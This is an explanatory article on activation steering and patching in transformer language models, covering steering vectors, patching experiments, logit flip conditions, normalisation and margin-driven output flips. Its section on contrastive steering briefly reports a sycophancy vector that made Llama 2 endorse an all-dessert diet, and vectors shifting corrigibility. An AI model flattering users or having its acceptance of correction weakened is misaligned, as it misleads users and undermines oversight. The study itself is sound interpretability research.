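# Activation steering and patching: when small internal edits change model outputs

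## What are activation steering and activation patching?

Activation steering and activation patching change a language model's output by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Neither technique changes the prompt or the model's trained weights. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations, for example to make the model's answers more positive. In patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. Researchers use steering mostly to control behaviour, and patching mostly to find out which parts of a model produce an answer. Both act on transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models.

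### From a prompt to the next token

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 152,064 tokens for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 201,088 for the gpt-oss models. The language model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which becomes the first hidden state at that token's position. A hidden state, written h, is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the model Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

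Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (FFN) then transforms the state at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. Simplified from the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, one layer computes

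u = h + Attention(h and the hidden states before it)

h_new = u + FFN(u)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. It therefore makes sense to add a vector from outside in the middle of a run, because later layers have no separate way of telling it apart from a vector that an earlier layer added.

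After the last layer, the next token depends on the hidden state at the last position, here the position of "in". Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The model normalises that state before using it. Llama 2, for instance, divides h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling the final hidden state has practically no effect on the output because the division cancels the doubling.

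The normalised state then meets the output weights, a matrix that contains one vector wᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. Their dot product is the token's score, or logit:

logitᵢ = wᵢ · norm(h)

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(logitᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(logitⱼ)

Suppose "Rome", "Paris" and "Italy" have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. Their probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%.

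Software still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so the answer is "Rome" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Paris" turns up in about one run in nine. The software then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next one. If an edit lowers the probability of "Rome" from 84% to 60%, greedy decoding still gives "Rome", but sampling gives more wrong answers over many runs.

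### Four ways to edit a hidden state

Any edit replaces h with h + δ, and the common edits differ in δ. The simplest uses δ = αv, where v is the steering direction and α is the strength. Full patching replaces h with h′, an activation from another run, so δ = h′ − h.

The other two edits change only part of the state. Let v̂ be a vector of length 1. The dot product v̂ · h measures how far h extends along v̂. Directional ablation subtracts (v̂ · h)v̂ from h, which removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. (Ablation means knocking out an activation, such as by setting all of it to zero or to its average over a dataset.) Subspace patching replaces the component along v̂ with the one from another run, whose activation is h′. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define the patched activation as h + (v̂ · h′ − v̂ · h)v̂. For a subspace with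 several dimensions, the edit uses a projection matrix P, and δ = P(h′ − h).

To see the differences in two dimensions, let h = (3, 1), h′ = (−1, 2), v = v̂ = (1, 0) and α = 2.

| Edit | New hidden state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αv | (5, 1) |
| Replace the activation | h′ | (−1, 2) |
| Remove the component along v̂ | h − (v̂ · h)v̂ | (0, 1) |
| Patch only the component along v̂ | h + (v̂ · h′ − v̂ · h)v̂ | (−1, 1) |

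Addition shifts every state by the same amount. Here it moves the first coordinate from 3 to 5, and it would move a coordinate of −1 only to 1. The result therefore depends on how much of the behaviour was already present in that context, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes as a major limitation of steering by addition. Ablation and patching instead set the final value directly. Subspace patching produces the state (−1, 1), which combines values from two runs and occurred in neither.

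### Building a steering vector from contrasting prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. To make a love vector, their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the activations h₊ and h₋ at a chosen layer, and takes v = h₊ − h₋. It then adds a multiple of v to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered with the love vector.

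The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts have in common, such as being one short English word. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues reported in the first version of *Activation Addition* that adding h₊ alone worked less well. They drew these sample completions in one run of top-3 sampling, which picks at random among the three most probable tokens, so they illustrate the method but give little evidence of how often it works.

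A single pair also carries accidents of wording into the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The method records the hidden state at the answer letter and computes

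v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

where N is the number of pairs. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so this is the mean activation on one set of examples minus the mean on the other. The two sets need not come in pairs at all, though pairing holds everything but the last token constant. One nuisance remains, because the two prompts differ in the letter as well as in the behaviour. The letter cancels out only if the target answer is A about as often as it is B.

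In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert for every meal and asks for an opinion. When twice the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was added at layer 13, Llama 2 7B called the diet a great idea that would save on cooking and cleaning. When the same amount was subtracted, the model declined to recommend the diet and pointed to the sugar, calories and fat.

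Results on multiple-choice tests were more mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise.

The source of the activations also affects how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention procedure fixed and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, before any answer existed, gave an average success rate of 48% across three models.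 Activations averaged over the tokens of answers that displayed the behaviour gave 20%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies more in states where the model is about to produce a behaviour than in states where the behaviour has already appeared. A "sycophancy vector" or "emoji vector" therefore depends on how it was extracted, and another method for the same concept may give a vector that works much better or worse.

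### Patching between two matched runs

Patching needs no averaging, only two prompts that differ in the right way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one. Everything after that place then recomputes from the altered value.
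3. Compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

If a patch moves the answer towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum. The usual measure of this shift is the logit difference, the gap between the logits of the two competing answers.

Both prompts are short English sentences to be completed with a location, so patching between them doesn't change those properties. A patch can only detect differences that the experimenter put into the prompts, so different pairs isolate different properties. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the prompt's language. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and one for its country finds the parts of the model that determine which fact it retrieves.

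Replacing the final hidden state at the last position always reproduces the source run's next-token probabilities exactly, because the next-token logits are computed from that state alone. Replacing an activation that is identical in both runs has no effect. Neither result shows how the model found the answer. Patching is informative when it replaces one part of the computation and the rest still comes from the other prompt.

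### Readouts and the linear representation hypothesis

A readout is a function that extracts a property from a hidden state. Later layers of the model may compute one, or a researcher may fit one to labelled examples, in which case it usually goes by the name of probe. The common form is linear:

r(h) = w · h + b

A movie-review probe, for example, would give positive values for favourable reviews and negative values for hostile ones. Steering has a very simple effect on such a readout:

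r(h + αv) = r(h) + α(w · v)

The readout changes in proportion to the strength, regardless of h. If the model itself used linear readouts of concepts such as sentiment, adding a vector would be a natural way to control the model.

The linear representation hypothesis is roughly the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. It remains a hypothesis, and the name covers several claims. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claims that simple linear probes can recover concepts from hidden states, that moving along a direction steers the output, and that hidden states are sums of such directions. Probes could recover a concept even if moving along its direction did not steer the output. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical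 Entailment* (2020) reports that small probes of BERT, an earlier language model, recovered the relation between two words (such as whether an elm is a kind of tree) at 34 of 36 locations in the network. The paper stresses that this result cannot show whether the model uses the information to reach its answer.

Sentiment provides some of the better evidence for the hypothesis. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote template reviews such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the slots with either positive or negative words. They used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. Two of these, the difference of means and the weights of a linear probe, gave almost parallel directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

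They also patched along such directions in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, and counted how often this reversed the predicted sentiment. Patching along the difference-of-means direction reversed it for 82% of the template reviews but only 17% of real review phrases. A direction trained specifically to make patching work reached 100% and 54%, and a random direction almost never had an effect. These models do have a sentiment direction that affects the output, but a vector computed from templates captured only part of what the model used on ordinary text.

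The hypothesis looks less plausible as a general law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong form, in which every feature has its own universal and disentangled direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Some features share a direction, and others lie along curved surfaces. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) examines representations of factual truth that span several dimensions.

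Researchers also dispute whether the linear representation hypothesis is precise enough to test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such claims are well defined only for a specific model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Steering can work even if the strong form of the hypothesis is false, because it needs only a direction that approximates the concept over a useful range. There is good evidence of such directions for some concepts.

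### Early history

The modern techniques date from about 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from causal statistics that separates a drug's direct effect from the effect it has through an intermediate step. In their worked example, a model that read "The nurse said that" gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passed through each neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set individual neurons to the values they had under the man prompt. This was patching, though they didn't use that name. The BERT study of the same year defined the "interchange intervention", which swaps one whole vector between two inputs. For steering, Subramani and colleagues showed in 2022 that a search by gradient descent could find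 vectors that make a model produce chosen sentences. In 2023, Activation Addition replaced the search with a subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues released contrastive activation addition that December and published it at the ACL conference in 2024. Its averaged vectors have since become a standard method.

### A smooth edit and an abrupt change

A researcher can vary all of these edits continuously, making α as small as desired. In an ordinary transformer, the logits depend continuously on the edited state, so a slightly larger edit gives slightly different logits. Models that route each token to a few "expert" sub-networks are an exception, because the routing can switch. The output tokens, however, are discrete, so the output can change from "Yes" to "No" without passing through anything in between.

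Bigelow and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say various statements typical of a given personality, and they steered it towards that personality with increasing strength. Over a moderate range, the log-odds of the matching answer rose roughly in a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b

The probability p therefore followed an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For example, if a = 4, b = −2 and "Yes" is the matching answer, the probability of "Yes" is 12% at α = 0, 50% at α = 0.5 and 88% at α = 1. Greedy decoding turns this curve into a step. The model always answers "No" at α = 0.49, where the probability of "Yes" is 49%, and always answers "Yes" at α = 0.51, where it is 51%. The answer then becomes part of the prompt for everything that follows, so a two-point change in probability can change the rest of the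 text. The value of α at which the answer switches depends on how far the selected token leads its rival and how quickly the edit closes that gap.

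## When does a linear edit change the selected output?

The switch from "No" to "Yes" is easiest to analyse when the edit comes at the very end of the model, after the final normalisation. Only the output weights still act on the hidden state there, so simple arithmetic gives the exact effect on every logit. If h is the normalised state and wₖ is the output vector of token k, then

logitₖ = wₖ · (h + δ) = wₖ · h + wₖ · δ

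*FLIP* (2026), a paper on editing vision-language models (which take images and text), uses the same identity. It adds that a linear formula is only approximate for an edit in an earlier layer, because the edit has to pass through the rest of the computation.

### The flip condition

Let i be the selected option and j the target. The margin is m = wᵢ · h − wⱼ · h, the lead that j has to make up. An edit raises j's logit by wⱼ · δ and i's by wᵢ · δ, so j overtakes i when

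(wⱼ − wᵢ) · δ > m

For steering, with δ = αv, this becomes

α (wⱼ − wᵢ) · v > m

The gap between the two logits shrinks by (wⱼ − wᵢ) · v per unit of α. If this dot product is positive, the logits become equal at α = m / ((wⱼ − wᵢ) · v). If it is zero or negative, no positive α makes them equal. A vector that raises both logits equally never changes their order, however large the increase.

For j to become the output, it must also beat every other option k:

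wⱼ · h + α wⱼ · v > wₖ · h + α wₖ · v for every k ≠ j

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about 150,000 inequalities. Most hardly matter in practice because most tokens start with much lower scores, but a token can catch up if v raises its score relative to the others.

### The range of strengths at which an option wins

Each logit changes linearly with α, starting at aₖ = wₖ · h with slope sₖ = wₖ · v. If option k has a smaller slope than option j, j's logit is higher than k's once α exceeds (aₖ − aⱼ) / (sⱼ − sₖ). If k has a larger slope, j's logit is higher only while α stays below (aⱼ − aₖ) / (sₖ − sⱼ). If the slopes are equal, the option with the higher starting logit stays ahead for every α.

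Option j therefore wins over a single interval of strengths, from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. The interval is empty if the lower end is above the upper end. At very large α, the slopes outweigh the starting values, so the option with the largest w · v wins regardless of the prompt.

A small example has three options and a three-dimensional state:

h = (2, 1, 0), w_A = (1, 1, 0), w_B = (0, 1, 2), w_C = (−1, 2, 1)

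The logits for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, so the model selects A. Steering with v = (−1, 1, 1) at strength α gives them slopes of 0, 3 and 4, so they become 3, 1 + 3α and 4α. B passes A at α = 2/3 and C passes B at α = 1, so the model selects B only between those two strengths.

| α | Logits of A, B, C | Selected option | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0 | A | 84%, 11%, 4% |
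| 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2 | A | 51%, 31%, 19% |
| 0.8 | 3, 3.4, 3.2 | B | 27%, 40%, 33% |
| 1.5 | 3, 5.5, 6 | C | 3%, 37%, 60% |

A researcher who tested only α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 would conclude that v cannot produce B. That conclusion would be correct for v = (−1, 1, 0), which gives slopes of 0, 1 and 3. B overtakes A at α = 2, but C has been ahead of both since α = 1.

Geometrically, the winning strengths form one interval because the states in which j has the highest logit make up a convex region with flat sides, and a straight line can pass through a convex region only once. Convexity also applies to patching: if the source run and the original run both select "Rome", any blend of their final states also selects "Rome".

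Some tokens may be impossible to select with an edit in any direction. If token j's output vector wⱼ is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, its logit is always the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be higher than all of them.

### What the final normalisation changes

Most edits reach the hidden state before the final normalisation, and so they also change the factor by which the model divides. For RMSNorm, the root-mean-square normalisation that Llama and Qwen models use, this makes no difference to the winner. If γ is the vector of learned weights, or gains, the logits are

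logitₖ = (γ ⊙ wₖ) · h / rms(h)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Folding the gains into the output weights, by writing w′ₖ = γ ⊙ wₖ, leaves a single positive number that divides every logit. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. The flip condition and the interval therefore hold exactly for the unnormalised state, with w′ in place of w and the margin measured before the division.

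The sizes of the gaps do change. As α grows, rms(h + αv) grows with it, and the logits level off at w′ₖ · v / rms(v). Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the logits do not depend on the prompt in this limit, including when the steering starts in an earlier layer and covers every position. They also looked at the ten most probable next tokens at α = 200 in a range of models. A vector for joy produced words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and a vector for apathy produced "okay" and "whatnot".

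LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, is less convenient. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(h), multiplies by gains and then adds a learned bias vector. The logits take the form

logitₖ = uₖ · h / σ(h) + bₖ

where uₖ is the output vector with the gains and the mean subtraction folded in, and bₖ is the dot product of wₖ with the bias vector. The division does not affect bₖ, so σ(h) no longer cancels when two options compete. Option j beats option i when

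(uⱼ − uᵢ) · h + σ(h)(bⱼ − bᵢ) > 0

Suppose the first term is −1, the bias favours j by 0.5 and σ(h) = 1. The total is −1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so i wins. Now add a large vector that leaves the first term at −1 but raises σ(h) to 4. The total becomes −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1 and j wins, although the edit had no component along uⱼ − uᵢ. The larger σ(h) reduced h's contribution to the logit difference until the bias outweighed it. Under RMSNorm, such an edit could not reorder i and j.

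Doubling the whole state still has no effect under LayerNorm, because both terms double. But σ(h + αv) is a curved function of α, so the logits are no longer linear in α even after rescaling. Option j may then score higher than i at low and high strengths but lower in between.

### The smallest flipping edit

Many different edits satisfy the flip condition, and one of them is the shortest. Write g = wⱼ − wᵢ. To bring j level with i, an edit needs g · δ = m. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so ‖g‖‖δ‖ must be at least m, and the edit must be at least m / ‖g‖ long. The edit that points along g reaches this bound:

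δ = m g / ‖g‖²

Anything slightly longer in the same direction puts j ahead.

In the example, the margin between A and B is 2, and g = w_B − w_A = (−1, 0, 2), so ‖g‖² = 5. The smallest edit that makes A and B tie is (−0.4, 0, 0.8), with length 2/√5, or about 0.89. It moves the state to (1.6, 1, 0.8), where A and B both have a logit of 2.6 and C has 1.2. If C had been ahead, a longer edit would have been necessary, and finding the shortest one that satisfies all the inequalities is a standard quadratic programming problem.

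Steering along v = (−1, 1, 1) reached the same tie with an edit of length 1.15. In general, an edit along v must have length m / (‖g‖ cos θ) to reach a tie, where θ is the angle between v and g. If cos θ is 0.1, the edit must be ten times as long as the smallest one, and most of it lies in directions that don't affect the choice between i and j.

Another option is to add the target's own output vector, w_B, which raises B's logit more than any other edit of the same length. But it also raises A's logit, and the two tie at 0.5 w_B = (0, 0.5, 1), which has length 1.12. This method can even increase the rival's lead. If the rival's vector is wᵢ = (3, 0) and the target's is wⱼ = (1, 1), adding wⱼ raises the target's logit by 2 and the rival's by 3.

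### Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry in a method called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). HDMI is designed to change how the model represents one property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. After "The key", for instance, a model gives "is" a higher logit than "are", and the aim is to reverse that order. HDMI computes the gradient of logit("are") − logit("is") with respect to the hidden state, adds a small multiple of that gradient to the state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The model then predicts the next token from the edited state.

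When the edit comes directly before the output weights, the gradient is g at every step, so the steps add up to one longer step along g. Khorasani and colleagues prove that an edit of length ε can raise the target's score relative to its rival's by at most ε‖g‖, and that a step along g achieves this maximum. Setting ε‖g‖ equal to m gives the smallest flipping edit again. They also show that a step along the target's output vector gains only ε‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is now the angle between g and that vector. That gain is negative in cases like the one with (3, 0) and (1, 1).

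Often several tokens would do equally well, such as "are" and "were". HDMI then adds up the logits of all the acceptable tokens and subtracts those of the unwanted ones. This sum can improve for irrelevant reasons, for example when the logit of a hopeless token rises from −10 to −5. *FLIP* defines the margin between two groups of tokens as

log Σ exp(logits of wanted tokens) − log Σ exp(logits of unwanted tokens)

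which is the log-odds of getting a wanted token rather than an unwanted one. Hopeless tokens contribute almost nothing to it. Neither formula accounts for tokens outside the two groups, so a different word may still win.

Earlier methods trained a probe to classify subjects as singular or plural, then edited the state until the probe's output changed. However, a probe may rely on a direction that the model doesn't use. To compare the methods, Khorasani and colleagues trained separate probes to check whether the edited state now indicated the new property and whether an unrelated property had stayed the same. They combined the two results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. On subject–verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences, HDMI scored 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.77 for AlterRep, the best of three probe-based methods. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI scored 0.89, against 0.61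 for the best alternative.

HDMI did not always score highest. On one set of sentences with displaced question words, it scored 0.63 in the Llama model, while a probe-based method scored 0.96. HDMI changed the intended property every time on that set, but it also disturbed the unrelated one. The scores come from probes of the edited state, so they don't measure how often the predicted word changed.

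### Choosing a direction when the readout is unknown

HDMI can compute its direction because the competing tokens and their output weights are known. For a concept such as truthfulness, a researcher may have only labelled examples. Suppose a later part of the model computes a linear readout of the concept, r(h) = w · h + b. The researcher must then find, without knowing w, a direction that is certain to raise r(h).

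The research group EleutherAI's answer, given in a blog post, is the difference-of-means vector v between the positive and negative examples. The argument assumes that the readout predicts the labels with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and never increase when a prediction moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, meets both requirements. The labels may contain mistakes, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's, as long as the readout still predicts those labels better than any constant guess.

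Under these assumptions w · v must be positive. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose w · v ≤ 0. Then the readout is on average no higher on positive examples than on negative ones.
2. Replace every reading by the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the average loss.
3. Replace both class averages by the overall average. This moves the positive class up or leaves it in place, and moves the negative class down or leaves it in place, so again the loss cannot increase.
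4. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

This guarantee holds only for positive multiples of v, the difference between the class means. For any other direction, some permissible readout's output moves the wrong way or not at all. Suppose v = (2, 0) and a researcher steers along (1, 1). A readout with w = (1, −3) has w · v = 2, but steering along (1, 1) lowers its output by 2. EleutherAI also proved that any w with w · v > 0 satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and a change of b, so the labels don't rule out this readout.

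This is a good reason to use difference-of-means vectors when we know little else, but the guarantee covers only the sign of the change. A readout with tiny weights can meet the assumption, so the gain may be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also applies to every linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant, including ones we don't want to change. If the truthful examples are longer on average, steering along v may also raise a readout of length. Keeping that readout fixed requires a different direction, which lacks the worst-case guarantee.

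The result can also apply to the difference logit("Yes") − logit("No"), computed directly from the edited state. If this readout satisfies the assumption, some finite α puts "Yes" ahead of "No". That α may be very large, and a third token may already have the highest logit at a smaller α.

### Greedy choice and sampling

The flip condition describes greedy decoding. When the software samples, the flip point has no special status. Before any further normalisation, the log-odds of the two options are

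log(pⱼ / pᵢ) = −m + α (wⱼ − wᵢ) · v

Bigelow and colleagues measured this kind of straight line over moderate strengths. The line passes through even odds at the flip point. In the three-option example at α = 0.8, greedy decoding always gives B, while sampling gives it only 40% of the time. Sampling software often divides the logits by a temperature first, which makes the line steeper or flatter without moving the flip point.

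A token's probability can also rise and then fall. With linear logits, its rate of change is

dpₖ/dα = pₖ (sₖ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability shifts to tokens with steeper slopes and s̄ increases. A token gains until s̄ reaches its own slope, and then it loses. B's probability peaks at about 42%, at α ≈ 1.02, just after C has overtaken it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this pattern for difference-of-means steering in a simplified model. Only the tokens with the largest slope keep rising throughout, and those with the smallest keep falling. They found similar rises and falls in real language models of several sizes.

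An edit that flips the greedy choice must also change the sampling probabilities by a minimum amount. The total variation between two probability distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which equals the total probability moved from some tokens to others. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proved that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap between the original probabilities of the old winner and the runner-up. This is because the old winner's loss in probability and the new winner's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. To flip a choice that starts at 84% against 11%, an edit has to move at least about 37 percentage points of probability. Even a large shift may not cause a flip, because the probability may move only among the losing tokens.

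### Evidence that flips happen at small margins

For a fixed steering vector and a fixed pair of options, α (wⱼ − wᵢ) · v is the same for every prompt. Option j overtakes option i on exactly the prompts whose margin is below that value, so the distribution of margins determines how many answers an edit will change.

Rounding errors act as small edits not aimed at any particular token, so they provide a natural test of how much margins matter. If no logit moves by more than ε, the top logit can fall by at most ε and another can rise by at most ε, so the top token can change only if the margin is at most 2ε.

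Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. With TinyLlama-1.1B, 59 of 100 maths prompts gave different outputs. The gap between the top two logits predicted which outputs changed, but the size of the change in the hidden states did not. The gap was 0.039 at the step where the outputs first diverged, compared with 5.733 at matched steps in the prompts that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16. The hidden states differed between the formats by about as much in the prompts that agreed (1.14) as in those that diverged (1.02).

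Batching causes similar errors, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles several requests at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the predictions Qwen2.5-0.5B made when requests were run alone with those it made in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed. All 62 had a margin below 0.05, as did 4.3% of predictions overall. Even in that low-margin group, about 96% stayed the same, because the error also has to favor the runner-up over the top choice.

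Larger rounding errors produced more flips. Over the same number of predictions in each format, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16, whose rounding steps are eight times as large as those of FP16. They also trained a model to keep its margins wider, which cut the number of flips from 197 to 128 but lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.9 percentage points. The remaining flips occurred at the same median margin as before, 0.125. Training had reduced the number of near-ties without changing the size of the rounding errors.

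The newly selected token is usually the previous runner-up. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studied batching in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that the selected token flipped in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the alternative token was among the top two in at least 94% of flips and among the top three in all flips. In the fifth, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of flips involved a token from outside the top 50, so checking only the runner-up would miss at least those flips.

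Compression disturbs a model much more than rounding does, since it stores the weights at lower precision or removes some of them. Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models and explained the flip rate with a simple approximation:

flip rate ≈ (density of margins near zero) × (average absolute change in margin) / 2

The factor of 2 appears because about half of the changes widen the margin. If 10% of steps have margins between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and compression changes margins by 0.2 on average, about 1% of steps should flip. Across five types of text, the measured rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction. The formula counts only swaps between the top two tokens, and these swaps made up a median of 87% of flips, so its accuracy comes partly from errors that cancel.

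Changes to the input show the same pattern. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made barely visible changes to images, such as a slight shift in exposure, and studied cases where a vision-language model then gave a different final answer. The gap between the top two probabilities (not logits) was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the 2,775 tokens where the outputs diverged, and for 11.7% of the 88,071 other tokens. By these figures, only about one in five tokens with a gap below 0.3 diverged, so a flip is possible but not likely when the margin is small.

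FlipDir, a method from Jung and colleagues, edits the hidden state only at steps where the margin is small. For Qwen3-VL-8B on science questions with altered exposure, it restored 64.5% of the answers that had flipped. Of the answers that the altered exposure had left unchanged, it kept 87.9% and flipped the rest, about one in eight.

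## What changes when the edit is made in an earlier layer or made stronger?

The output weights determine exactly how an edit to the final hidden state changes each logit. But most steering edits are made in middle layers, so they pass through every later attention and feed-forward block. Those blocks may strengthen, redirect or partly cancel the edit. The flip condition is then only approximate, and its accuracy depends on the layer, the prompt and the strength of the edit.

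### Estimating the flipping strength from the gradient

Let m(h) be the margin between the selected option i and the target j, now as a function of the hidden state h at the edited layer. Its gradient ∇m lists how fast the margin changes with each entry of h. For a small edit,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m · v

The estimated flipping strength is the α that brings the right-hand side to zero:

α ≈ m / (−∇m · v)

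The minus sign appears because a useful edit lowers the margin. At the final normalised state, ∇m is wᵢ − wⱼ, and the estimate reduces to the exact condition. In an earlier layer, ∇m = Jᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ), where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which the final state changes as the edited state changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this gradient in one backward pass.

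The shortest edit that should produce a tie is −m∇m / ‖∇m‖², by the same argument as before. If there are several rivals, a researcher can compute α for each, and the rival with the smallest positive α should overtake first.

A single neuron can upset the estimate. In the earlier three-option example, steering along v = (−1, 1, 1) gave A a margin of 2 − 3α over B, so B drew level at α = 2/3. Now suppose the edit comes one layer earlier, and that this layer contains a neuron that stays inactive until the third entry of the state exceeds 0.5. Above that point, it subtracts c times the excess from the third entry. The margin becomes

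m(α) = 2 − 3α + 2c · max(0, α − 0.5)

The neuron is inactive at α = 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient there, so the estimate is 2/3 for every c.

| c | Margin above α = 0.5 | Estimated tie | Actual tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − 3α | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 − α | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | never |
| −1.5 | 3.5 − 6α | 0.67 | 0.58 |

### What the gradient leaves out

Real feed-forward blocks contain thousands of such neurons, with smoother thresholds. Attention adds a second kind of curvature. An edit changes which earlier positions the edited position attends to and what information later positions can receive from it. Attention weights come from a softmax, which responds weakly to small changes in the scores when one weight is close to 1. Suppose an attention head splits its weight 99% to 1% between two positions. A patch that makes their scores equal changes the split to 50–50,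 whereas a gradient-based estimate gives a fall from 99% to only about 94%.

Normalisation also makes the response nonlinear. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that each block normalises the state before using it, so an edit changes the direction of the vector the block reads but not its length. Once the edit is large, doubling it less than doubles the change in direction. Still, normalisation may not be the main reason the response is nonlinear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 small with a copy fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm and found that first-order estimates of patching effects were no more accurate in the copy.

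Individual layers are fairly close to linear. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed the Jacobian of each layer of Gemma-2-2B at 50 inputs and measured how well the dominant directions of these matrices agreed. An exactly linear layer would have the same Jacobian at every input and score 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but was only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about the same concept.

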